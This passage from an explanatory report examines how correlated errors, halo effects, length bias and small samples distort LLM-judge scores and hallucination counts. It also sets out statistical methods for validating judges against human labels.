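Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Across pairs of judges, the average correlation between errors was φ = 0.391.

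The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. If each judge's error has variance v, the average of k correlated judges has an error variance of v[1 + (k − 1)φ]/k, while the average of n independent judges has v/n. Setting the two equal gives:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes.

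The nine-judge panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges were predicted to reach about 94%. On a second dataset, the panel reached 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing only the best judge from each family increased the overlap in errors, leaving seven judges worth 1.93 independent votes. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

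Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. A bigger limitation is that the judges classified sentences rather than grading answers by different models, so the study doesn't show how often a panel would rank two models in the wrong order.

In the example with models A and B, nine independent judges might do no better than one. If each judge has a 50% chance of passing any of B's wrong answers, so does their majority. If each judge instead passed 40% of the wrong answers, a majority of nine independent judges would pass about 27%, but if all nine passed the same 40%, their majority would still pass 40%.

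The overlap persists with newer judges and with a different type of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent LLM judges with two decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text. The LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the errors that one decision model was most confident about, and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, the judges would have repeated about half. Most of the judges also gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded scales, so they may share a scoring convention as well as mistakes.

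### When a hallucination count has the same fault

Hallucination counts can also be biased towards one side of a comparison. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* concerns three AI agents planning a trip, where the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. The agents either exchanged no messages or saw everything their teammates wrote. The original judge flagged any statement incompatible with six facts about the trip. The hallucination rate it measured rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents shared their messages, which looked as if the wrong city was spreading from one agent to the others.

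Three new judges then separated the wrong values that an agent asserted from those it only reported as someone else's claim.

| What the new judges counted | No messages | Shared messages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted as the agent's own | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Reported as someone else's claim | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Both together | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

The whole increase came from messages that attributed the wrong city to someone else. Of 50 messages by the booking agent's teammates, 49 did this and one gave the right city. The author withdrew an earlier version's claim that sharing messages spreads errors.

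The false effect was almost as large as possible. The wrong city affected two of the six facts, the destination and the airport, and the teammates wrote five of every eight messages that the judge scored. If all of the teammates' messages mentioned both wrong values, the rate would rise by 2/6 × 5/8 ≈ 0.208. These messages actually contributed 0.204, even though none of them asserted either value.

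The corrected result is less certain than the fault in the original count, because it comes from ten trials with shared messages and no person has checked the new labels. In later trials with two Claude judges, asserted errors fell by 0.051 when both judges had to agree that a message asserted an error, and rose by 0.016 when one judge was enough. With Llama agents, 2 of 40 teammate messages did assert the wrong city.

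The same fault could affect a comparison between models if one of them often mentions misconceptions to correct them. In the eight-model benchmark, G made 118 false statements and F made 130. If G also corrected 20 common myths and the judge counted each one as a hallucination, G's count would rise to 138 and it would appear less truthful than F. Adding more questions of the same kind would not remove the error, because G would correct more myths as well.

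## How judge errors change the correlation with hallucination counts

In the eight-model benchmark, the judge's scores and the hallucination counts have a correlation of −0.94. Errors in the scores or the counts can make such a correlation weaker or stronger than the true one, or even reverse its sign. The effect depends on how much error each contains and whether the two sets of errors are related.

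### A formula for the observed correlation

Suppose a model's overall score S is the score that its fidelity deserves, A, plus an error a. Its hallucination count H is the true count, B, plus an error b. If neither error has anything to do with A or B, the covariance of the score and the count (their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) has only two parts:

cov(S, H) = cov(A, B) + cov(a, b)

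The score's reliability, R_S, is the share of its variance that comes from A. The standard deviation of A is therefore √R_S times that of S, and the standard deviation of the error a is √(1 − R_S) times that of S. The same holds for the count and its reliability, R_H. Substituting these values and dividing by the standard deviations of S and H gives:

observed correlation = r × √(R_S × R_H) + r_e × √((1 − R_S) × (1 − R_H))

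Here r is the correlation between the true values A and B, and r_e is the correlation between the errors a and b.

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) derives an equivalent formula for laboratory measurements. If the errors are unrelated, r_e is 0 and only the first term remains. The observed correlation is then closer to zero than the true one, an effect Spearman described in 1904. If the errors are related, the second term can add to the first, cancel it or outweigh it, and collecting more data does not remove this effect.

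The formula assumes that errors add to the true values and are unrelated to them. Judges can break this assumption. The simulated judges in Kim, Garg and colleagues' study of correlated errors tended to overrate weak models and underrate strong ones. If a judge only compresses the scale in this way, the correlation doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on scale, but random error then makes up more of the remaining variation. It is a bigger problem if the hallucination count misses a larger share of strong models' false statements, perhaps because they are subtler. The count's errors then vary with the models' true quality, which can make the correlation look stronger than it is.

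The reliability in this formula, R_S, may be lower than a published reliability, because the usual estimates count a consistent bias as a real difference between models, while here it is part of the error.

### From the true correlation to the observed one

The table applies the formula to five invented cases.

| True correlation r | R_S | R_H | Error correlation r_e | First term | Second term | Observed correlation |
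|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.45 | 0 | −0.45 |
| −0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.45 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| −0.60 | 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.6 | −0.45 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| −0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.6 | −0.15 | +0.30 | +0.15 |

Independent errors weaken a true correlation of −0.60 to an observed −0.45. If the errors have a correlation of −0.6, the observed value is −0.60, which is correct only because the shared error happens to offset the weakening from random error. When the true correlation is 0, shared error alone can produce −0.40. In the last row, the shared error is strong enough to make models with higher scores appear to hallucinate more, when they actually hallucinate less.

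A reader usually has to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. If the observed correlation is −0.60 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7, the true correlation would be −0.80 if the errors are independent, about −0.51 if the correlation between them (r_e) is −0.9, and almost −1 if r_e is +0.6. Knowing both reliabilities is therefore not enough to recover the true correlation.

### Where shared error comes from

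The most direct source is a judge that supplies both numbers, since one missed falsehood distorts both.

Suppose models P and Q each answer 200 questions, and 100 of each model's answers contain one false statement. A judge gives an answer 5 if it finds a false statement and 9 if it does not, and the benchmark's makers count hallucinations from the same findings. The judge finds 80 of P's false statements but only 30 of Q's, because Q's sound more plausible.

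| Model | True number of false statements | Hallucination count from the judge | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 80 | 7.4 |
| Q | 100 | 30 | 8.4 |

Q appears better by both measures, but the two models are equally accurate. If the benchmark included six more models with the same true count and different detection rates, the correlation between score and count would be exactly −1, but this would show only that the judge's scores are consistent with its own counts.

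Using a second judge for the count helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. In Kohli's sentence-classification test, the errors of pairs of judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A shared mistake that makes one judge's score too high makes the other's count too low, so the same correlation here would correspond to an error correlation (r_e) of about −0.39. If the true correlation were 0 and both reliabilities were 0.5, the observed correlation would still be about −0.20.

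Adding questions does not solve the problem either. In the invented benchmark, the variance of the models' average scores is 0.946, and 0.20 of this comes from the judge's lasting tendency to favour some models. Suppose the count, measured in comparable units, has the same variance, and the same tendency shifts it by an equal amount in the opposite direction. If the scores and count share no other error, the tendency adds −0.20/0.946 ≈ −0.21 to the observed correlation. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, less random error lowers the total variance to 0.905, so the false contribution grows slightly to −0.22.

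### The halo effect

If a judge's general impression of an answer affects each rating (the halo effect), its errors may be related even when it finds every false statement it looks for. A well-written answer might get a higher score and also have fewer of its doubtful statements flagged. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a similar problem in which LLM judges conflate qualities such as fluency and relevance. They treat it as a failure of discriminant validity, the extent to which ratings of different qualities measure different things.

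In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of overlap in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from real users. Four judges compared each model's answer with a baseline model's. In a single response, they rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Although they were prompted not to mix the criteria, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, were above 0.93.

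These correlations do not prove a halo effect, because some models may write answers that are both more accurate and better in style. The models in this test ranged from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. With such a wide range of ability, even a careful judge's ratings would tend to rise and fall together.

Feuer and his co-authors also had judges rate single criteria in separate runs. The absolute scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. The overlap between criteria therefore probably doesn't come only from asking for six ratings at once. Either the models do rank similarly on the different criteria, or a general impression affects the judge even when it rates only one of them.

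The researchers also tested whether the five ratings explained the overall verdict. They fitted a regression, which predicts the verdict from a weighted sum of the ratings, and a more flexible version that allowed for curved relationships and interactions between ratings.

| Judge | Variance in the overall verdict that the ratings did not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
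| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–90% |

Feuer and colleagues interpret the unexplained variance as a sign that judges do not follow their rubrics. Their study design probably exaggerates this failure. They told judges to reconsider each criterion's weight for every question, but their regression used one set of weights for all questions, so even a judge that followed this instruction would leave some variance unexplained. They also recorded a tie whenever they could not extract a rating, which happened with about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's ratings in the two main settings.

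*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, applied factor analysis to 12,000 individual judgements by GPT-4o on the same benchmark. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that could explain why ratings move together. Correctness, completeness and style all depended heavily on one factor, with loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 (1 would mean that the factor fully determined the rating). The full set of published loadings implies a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style. Conciseness and safety had loadings close to 0 on this factor, so GPT-4o did not give an answer the same rating on everything, but its correctness ratings were hard to separate from its style ratings.

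A benchmark's makers therefore can't assume that adding a hallucination rating to the judge's existing prompt will give them independent evidence. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey of rubrics that each additional criterion creates more ways for the ratings to interfere with one another. A person who supplies both the score and the count could introduce the same error, since the judges in Sunkavalli's study were not clearly more prone to the halo effect than trained raters.

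### Answer length

Length can affect the score and the hallucination count even when they come from different judges. A longer answer usually makes more claims and so has more chances to be wrong. If the judge giving the score also favours longer answers, the score and the count rise together, and the expected negative correlation becomes weaker or even positive. A judge that penalises wordiness would instead give lower scores to the answers that tend to have more hallucinations, which could produce a negative correlation even if it checked no facts.

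Only part of this counts as error in the formula. If a longer answer really contains more false statements, those statements belong to the true count and affect r. If the counter wrongly flags more statements because there are more to check, the extra flags are errors and affect r_e. The two effects cannot be separated using the observed correlation alone.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) uses simulated data to show that standard checks can miss a length bias. Kishore generated scores for 120 short written requests, as if three LLM judges had graded each request five times under each of four prompts, and made the LLM scores, but not the human ones, rise with length.

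The simulated judges looked excellent by the usual measures. Their scores, averaged over the three judges and four prompts, had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the average human scores. The mean LLM and human scores were also almost equal. Kishore found the length bias only by testing whether length predicted the gap between the LLM and human scores. For each standard deviation of length, about 9.5 words, the LLM score rose by 0.23 points more than the human score on a scale from 0 to 5. Length had a correlation of 0.56 with the LLM scores and 0.38 with the human scores.

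The length bias made the judges look more reliable. The variance attributed to real differences between requests was 1.089 for the LLM scores and 0.871 for the human scores. Adding 0.23 points per standard deviation of length to the human scores would raise their variance by about 0.22, enough to explain the whole gap. The example shows that judges with a bias of this size can pass the usual tests of reliability and agreement, but it can't show how strongly real judges favour length, because Kishore built the bias into the data.

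Research on real models shows how length can distort a comparison when it affects both measures. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) examines methods that estimate how uncertain a model is about its answer. Researchers test these methods by checking whether wrong answers receive higher uncertainty, often labeling answers right or wrong automatically. One common method multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so longer answers tend to look more uncertain. ROUGE-L F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, also gives longer answers lower scores. When researchers use the two together, a long answer looks both uncertain and wrong, whether or not it is.

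The effect was large enough to change the ranking of methods. An answer's length alone was a competitive estimate of uncertainty when the labels came from word overlap or similar automatic measures, but it ranked last when they came from LLM judges. Santilli and his co-authors also prove that labelling errors unrelated to the uncertainty estimates do not systematically favour any method, while related errors do.

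LLM judges had the least length bias of the labelling methods tested and agreed most closely with human labels on 450 answers. But the judges were comparing answers with a reference, on questions with a single correct answer. Length may matter more when a judge scores a long, open-ended answer from 0 to 10. Santilli and colleagues also warn that if the same model supplies both the uncertainty estimate and the correctness label, the errors in the two are likely to be related.

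Human labels do not necessarily remove the problem, because people may share a judge's preference for length and formatting. Chen and colleagues analysed MT-Bench votes that suggest they do.

### Comparing answers and comparing models

The correlation across individual answers can differ greatly from the correlation across models' averages. In this invented example, three models each give three answers, and model Z gives the most detailed ones.

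| Model | Score and number of false statements for each answer | Average score | Average number of false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 and 2; 6 and 1; 7 and 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Y | 6 and 3; 7 and 2; 8 and 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Z | 7 and 4; 8 and 3; 9 and 2 | 8 | 3 |

Within each model, answers with more false statements get lower scores, and the correlation between score and number of false statements is −1. Across the three models' averages, the correlation is +1, because the judge gives higher scores to more detailed answers and the more detailed models make more false statements. Across all nine answers, the two patterns cancel and the correlation is 0.

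A user could rely on these scores to decide which of Z's answers to check, but a user who relied on them to choose the most accurate model would pick the worst one. The reverse can also happen. If a judge scores mainly on polish, and more capable models write both more polished and more accurate answers, the models' average scores will correlate strongly and negatively with their hallucination counts. Within a single model, however, a low score might still be unrelated to whether an answer is false.

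The two correlations can also differ even when the true relationship is the same, because averaging removes much of the random error. Suppose the true correlation is −0.90 both across answers and across models, and the errors are independent. If the score and the count have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for single answers, the observed correlation across answers is −0.40. If averaging raises both reliabilities to 0.9, the observed correlation across models is −0.81, although the judge is no better at grading individual answers.

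### What eight models can establish

A correlation across models has only as many data points as there are models. Eight models that answer 200 questions each produce 1,600 answers, but still only eight pairs of averages. A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts a correlation r into a quantity z whose error is roughly normal:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

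For r = −0.73 and n = 8, z is −0.929 and its standard error is 0.447. The 95% interval for z is −0.929 ± 0.877, which converts back to correlations from about −0.95 to −0.05. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from almost perfect to close to zero. With 30 models and the same r, the interval would be −0.86 to −0.50.

Small samples also tend to exaggerate reported results. With eight models, a Pearson correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.50, any significant negative correlation would overstate its strength.

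The invented benchmark's correlation of −0.94 has an interval of −0.99 to −0.69. The scores had a reliability of 0.74, so if the errors were independent, even a perfect count could have a long-run correlation with them no stronger than √0.74 ≈ 0.86. The observed correlation is stronger, which could be a sign of shared error. But −0.86 lies well within the interval, so chance could also explain the excess.

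The interval covers only the uncertainty from the small sample of models, not bias from shared error. Testing many more models with the same faulty judge would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Two ratings from one prompt

*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* shows how these problems can affect a published result. The paper proposes evaluating models partly by their internal behaviour, including entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. To test whether models with lower entropy were also more truthful, the researchers had eight models answer 40 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the responses against reference answers, without knowing which model had written each response.

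A single prompt asked Claude for two ratings of each answer.

| Rating | Value | Meaning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | False or hallucinated |
| Reliability | 1 | Partly correct or too hedged |
| Reliability | 2 | Fully correct and reliable |
| Hallucination | 1 | Asserts something false |

Models with lower entropy had higher reliability ratings (Spearman's ρ = −0.73, p = 0.04) and lower hallucination rates (ρ = +0.72, p = 0.045). These correlations are close to the same finding, so they do little to confirm each other. The two measures overlap by definition, since the lowest reliability rating is for answers that are false or hallucinated. Both also come from a single response by the same judge, Claude, so a false statement that Claude missed would probably distort both.

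Both comparisons also use the same entropy values and the same eight models, so the first result largely determines the second. Entropy has a correlation of −0.73 with reliability. If reliability and the hallucination rate had a correlation of −0.95 across the models, entropy's correlation with the hallucination rate would have to be between +0.48 and +0.91. A value of +0.72 would then add little new evidence.

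Claude's mistakes can inflate the correlation between its scores and its hallucination counts because they affect both. They do not automatically inflate either measure's correlation with entropy, which does not come from the judge. Random mistakes would weaken both correlations with entropy. Mistakes would inflate them only if they were related to entropy, for example if low-entropy models stated falsehoods more confidently and Claude therefore missed more of them. The researchers could not test for this because they collected no human labels.

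The small number of models adds further uncertainty. The interval of −0.95 to −0.05 applies only roughly to the reliability result, because Fisher's method is designed for Pearson correlations. Five of the eight models are sizes of Qwen2.5, so they also vary less than eight unrelated models would. The researchers did not adjust the p-values for multiple tests. Neither p-value is below 0.025, the threshold under a simple correction for just these two tests, although this correction is too strict for results that overlap so much.

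Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models tend to know more, and they also had lower entropy (the correlation between entropy and the logarithm of the parameter count was −0.85). In a related test without the judge, the researchers compared entropy with accuracy on 200 multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions. The correlation was −0.80, but it weakened to −0.29 (p = 0.48) after they controlled for size.

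They give no size-controlled figure for Claude's ratings, but a similar drop is plausible. If the reliability ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with size, the standard formula for removing the effect of a third variable would give:

[−0.73 − (−0.85 × 0.80)] / √[(1 − 0.85²) × (1 − 0.80²)] ≈ −0.16

The researchers acknowledge that entropy varies with model size and describe the associations as indicative. Their results could reflect a real link between entropy and truthfulness, or simply that larger models have lower entropy and make fewer false statements.

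## Checking a judge against human labels

A judge's scores can be consistent from run to run, and can correlate closely with its own hallucination counts, without measuring fidelity. To test whether they measure it, a benchmark's makers need qualified people to check some of the same answers. The usefulness of those human labels depends on which answers people check, what they look for and whether they have seen the judge's verdict.

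### Choosing and labelling the answers

The sample should include answers from every model on the benchmark, because a judge that is accurate on most models may still be lenient towards one. It also needs enough wrong answers. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. If the judge correctly marks three of those five as wrong, its estimated specificity is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 23% to 88%.

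Labelling a larger share of the answers the judge failed makes it easier to find wrong ones, but it distorts the error rates unless the researchers correct for it. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong. It fails 40 of the wrong answers and 50 of the 950 correct ones, so its specificity (the share of wrong answers it fails) is 80% and its sensitivity (the share of correct answers it passes) is about 95%. If people label all 90 failed answers and a random 90 of the 910 passed ones, they will find about 41 wrong answers, 40 of which the judge failed. Its specificity will then appear to be 98% and its sensitivity only 64%. Because the sample includes only about one in ten of the passed answers, giving each of them ten times the weight corrects both figures.

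Annotators need to know the subject, and they should label facts and reasoning separately. They could list an answer's false statements and then mark the first invalid step, if there is one. If they gave only a single label for quality, they could overlook a faulty argument because its conclusion was correct, and a judge that ignored reasoning could still match their label. Training annotators also helps. For *Judge's Verdict*, Han and colleagues used annotators with relevant expertise and required them to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks before the main work began.

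Labellers should not see the judge's score. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Build an expert judge* suggests a faster method, in which an LLM drafts the labels and reasons and experts correct them. An expert who reads a plausible reason for passing an answer may not look for an error that the reason doesn't mention. The final label would then match the judge partly because a similar model proposed it.

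The answers used for the final test should also be new. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends revising the judge's prompt until it agrees with people on 30 to 50 labelled examples, then testing it on 20 others. Without the second set, a developer might not notice that the prompt fits the first examples but fails on others. Twenty examples give only a rough estimate, though, since a judge that agrees with people on 17 of them could have a true agreement rate anywhere from 64% to 95%. And if the developer revises the prompt after a bad result, the same 20 are no longer a fair test.

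### Why raw agreement misleads

The judge in the example above agrees with the human labels on 940 of the 1,000 answers, while a judge that passed every answer would agree on 950.

| Judge | Correct answers passed | Wrong answers failed | Agreement | Cohen's κ | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 950 of 950 | 0 of 50 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Finds most errors | 900 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 94% | 0.54 | 0.75 |

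Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of passes and fails:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. People passed 95% of the answers, and the judge that finds most errors passed 91%. By chance they would both pass 0.95 × 0.91 = 86.45% of the answers and both fail 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.45%, so Pₑ is 0.869. This gives κ = (0.94 − 0.869)/(1 − 0.869) ≈ 0.54. For the judge that passes everything, Pₑ is 0.95, the same as its observed agreement, so κ is 0.

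Kappa also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, κ would rise from 0.54 to 0.75, while Youden's J would not change. A kappa from one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a benchmark with a different share of wrong answers, and a validation should report sensitivity and specificity as well.

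Google gave similar advice in October 2026. It warned that a lenient judge can look accurate when most test items are valid, and recommended measures that correct for chance, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The Chrome for Developers guide still uses raw agreement, with 85% as an example target, but it reduces the problem by including more failures than passes. In its example of 10 passes and 20 failures, a judge that passed everything would score only 33%. Even with that mix, 26 correct verdicts out of 30 could mean a J of 0.80 if all four mistakes were missed failures, or 0.60 if all four were good outputs that the judge rejected.

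The October guidance also recommends repeating the grading and using at least two different models on the same output. It suggests that agreement between models can help reveal a decline in quality without immediate human review. Comparing models is useful as a warning system, but it can't replace human labels because, as Kohli found, judges share mistakes.

### What correlation with human scores leaves out

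Many validations report how closely a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Correlation doesn't show whether the judge scores every answer too high or too low by the same amount. It also depends on what the people scored. If they rated overall quality, the scores may correlate only because both the judge and the people rate clear writing higher.

Han and colleagues designed a two-stage test that also catches judges whose scores are consistently too high or too low. Three annotators and 54 LLM judges scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference answer. Thirty-six judges passed the first stage, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 between a judge's scores and the annotators' average.

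The second stage compares the judge's average kappa with the annotators' own:

z = (κ of the judge − mean κ of the annotators) / standard deviation of the annotators' κ

The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. Han and colleagues call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1, meaning it agreed with the annotators more than they usually agreed with one another. Twenty-three judges were human-like and four were super-consistent. The other nine had passed the correlation test but did not agree with the annotators closely enough to be in either group.

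The second threshold is partly arbitrary. The standard deviation comes from only three annotators, and if they agree with one another about equally well, it will be tiny and even a good judge may fail. With a limit of 0.5 instead of 1, 18 judges would have passed instead of 27, and with a limit of 1.96, 33 would have passed. The study also pooled answers from four models, so a judge's kappa doesn't show whether it treated them equally. Mixtral 8x22B, the judge with the highest z, had also written some of the answers.

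### The Alternative Annotator Test

Neither kappa nor correlation has an obvious pass mark. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a yes-or-no test of whether a judge could replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 answers, and it doesn't assume anyone knows the correct labels.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each answer, measure how well the judge's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the excluded annotator's label matches them. For categories, the measure is the share of people who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
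2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of answers on which the judge matched the others at least as well as the excluded person did, and ρ_person, the share on which the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether ρ_judge is greater than ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using an LLM. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
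4. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct the results for the number of tests.
5. Calculate the winning rate, which is the share of annotators for whom the judge passed. The judge can replace a human annotator if the winning rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts label 100 answers. With the first expert left out, the judge matches the other two better on 10 answers, the expert matches them better on 12, and the two tie on 78. Then ρ_judge is 0.88 and ρ_person is 0.90. The standard deviation of the difference on single answers is 0.47, which gives:

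t = (0.90 − 0.88 − ε) / (0.47/√100)

With ε = 0.2, t is about −3.8 and the judge easily passes against this expert. With ε = 0.1, t is −1.7 and the p-value is about 0.046, which is too high to pass after correcting for three tests. The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance ε, and a judge can pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace.

The basic test can also pass a useless judge when nearly all the answers are correct. Suppose the three experts agree that 5 of the 100 answers are wrong, and the judge marks all 100 correct. It ties with each expert on 95 answers and loses on five, so ρ_judge is 0.95 and ρ_person is 1. The difference of 0.05 is within the allowance even with ε = 0.1, so the judge beats all three experts. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for unbalanced labels, which a benchmark of strong models would need because most of the answers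 would be correct.

Their own results show a hint of this problem. On SummEval, a collection of expert ratings of news summaries, Mistral 7B's scores correlated at only 0.12 with the human scores, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o. But Mistral did better than GPT-4o on average ρ_judge (0.62 against 0.48), though neither model passed the test. The researchers attribute Mistral's better result partly to unbalanced labels.

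The researchers tried six models on ten collections of human labels, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some form of prompt. The results varied with the quality being rated. On SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency, the rating closest to fidelity. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The test can detect a change that has little effect on correlation. When the researchers added four labelled examples to GPT-4o mini's prompt for SummEval, the model's correlation with the experts rose from 0.49 to 0.60, while its average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77. They think the examples brought the model's use of the scale closer to the experts'.

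*AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the idea to cases where different people label different answers. It repeatedly draws a sample of answers and a fixed number of human labels for each, then replaces one of the human labels with the judge's. The judge passes if the labels in the mixed panel agree with each other about as well as those in the all-human panel. The test often needed only about 100 answers. LLMs passed in about half of the setups, and the result depended mainly on the task.

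### An ordinary validation

Most studies that use a judge run a much simpler check. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, for example, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to write more warmly, and the probability of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. GPT-4o graded the answers by comparing them with a known correct answer and a known wrong one. Two of the researchers then labelled 235 responses by the same criteria.

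| Pair of raters | Agreement | Cohen's κ |
|---|---|---|
| The two researchers | 95.7% | 0.917 |
| GPT-4o and the first researcher | 90.2% | 0.814 |
| GPT-4o and the second researcher | 86.0% | 0.733 |

These percentages correspond to 10, 23 and 33 disagreements. Because there were only two possible labels, these counts imply that GPT-4o contradicted both researchers on 23 responses and agreed with the first researcher on all 10 responses where the two differed. The judge was therefore wrong on about one response in ten by the researchers' shared standard, and that standard may be slightly closer to one researcher's reading of the criteria than to the other's.

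This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o can apply the study's criteria to questions with known answers. But the criteria are lenient. Under the prompt's rule, the judge should pass a response if any part of it matches the correct answer. One question asked in which North African country Yves Saint Laurent was born. A warm model correctly named Algeria, but added that his family moved to France when he was six months old, when he actually moved to Paris as a teenager. A judge or a person following the rule would pass this response, so the kappa of 0.814 doesn't measure how well the judge detects false details.

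The validation also gives limited support to the study's main comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues sampled from both warm and original models but did not report agreement separately for each. If about half of the 235 responses came from warm models, wrongly failing nine more warm responses than original ones would create a gap of nearly 8 points, about the size of the main effect. (This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers also balanced the sample by the judge's verdict.)

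Some of their other tests make the finding more credible. Controlling for response length reduced the effect only to 6.99 points, and two models trained on the same conversations in a cold style mostly kept their accuracy. However, GPT-4o also graded the cold responses, so this control can't rule out that it grades warm writing more harshly. There is no sign that it does, and the researchers could check by splitting their existing labels into warm and original responses.

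### How closely judges match medical experts

Results from one task may not carry over to another. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviewed 134 studies and compared the results of those that reported common measures of agreement with experts.

| Measure | Studies compared | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's κ | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

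The three rows cover different sets of studies, so the table doesn't show that judges do better on one measure than on another. The lower correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical text rated on several qualities at once. Judges tended to do better on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In one study, raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59, because most ratings were in one category.

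A judge can also do well on ordinary cases and badly on altered ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts, its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on the original concepts and 0.24 on altered versions. Benchmark makers who validate a judge mainly on easy answers may miss this kind of weakness.

### When people disagree with one another

Another judge in the healthcare review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching any one expert is an easy standard, because if the labels are "pass" and "fail" and the experts disagree, either verdict matches someone. But the gap also raises the objection that people may be too unreliable to serve as the standard.

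The objection has some force even when people make few mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a judge marks every answer correctly, and a human labeller makes random mistakes on 5% of the answers. The labeller will mark about 95 answers as wrong, but only about half of them really are. Measured against these labels, the perfect judge has a specificity of 50%, a J of about 0.50 and a kappa of 0.63. It looks worse than the earlier judge that missed 10 of the 50 wrong answers by specificity and J, but not by kappa.

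Using several labellers helps a lot if their mistakes are independent. With three labellers who each mislabel 5% of the answers, the majority label is wrong on 0.7%, and the perfect judge's J rises to about 0.88. The benefit is smaller if the labellers share a misconception or read unclear instructions in the same way.

Annotators can also settle many disputes about facts by looking up the evidence, which they can't do for disputes about style. They should still report how often they agreed before discussing the answers, because a label that everyone accepts after a long argument may not have been obvious. Where the evidence supports two readings, a third label such as "questionable" is more accurate than a forced choice.

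If researchers recheck only the answers on which the judge and the labellers disagree, the measured agreement will be too high, because some labels will change in the judge's favour while mistakes that the judge and the labellers share will stay in the data. Rechecking a random sample of the agreements as well would show how common those shared mistakes are.

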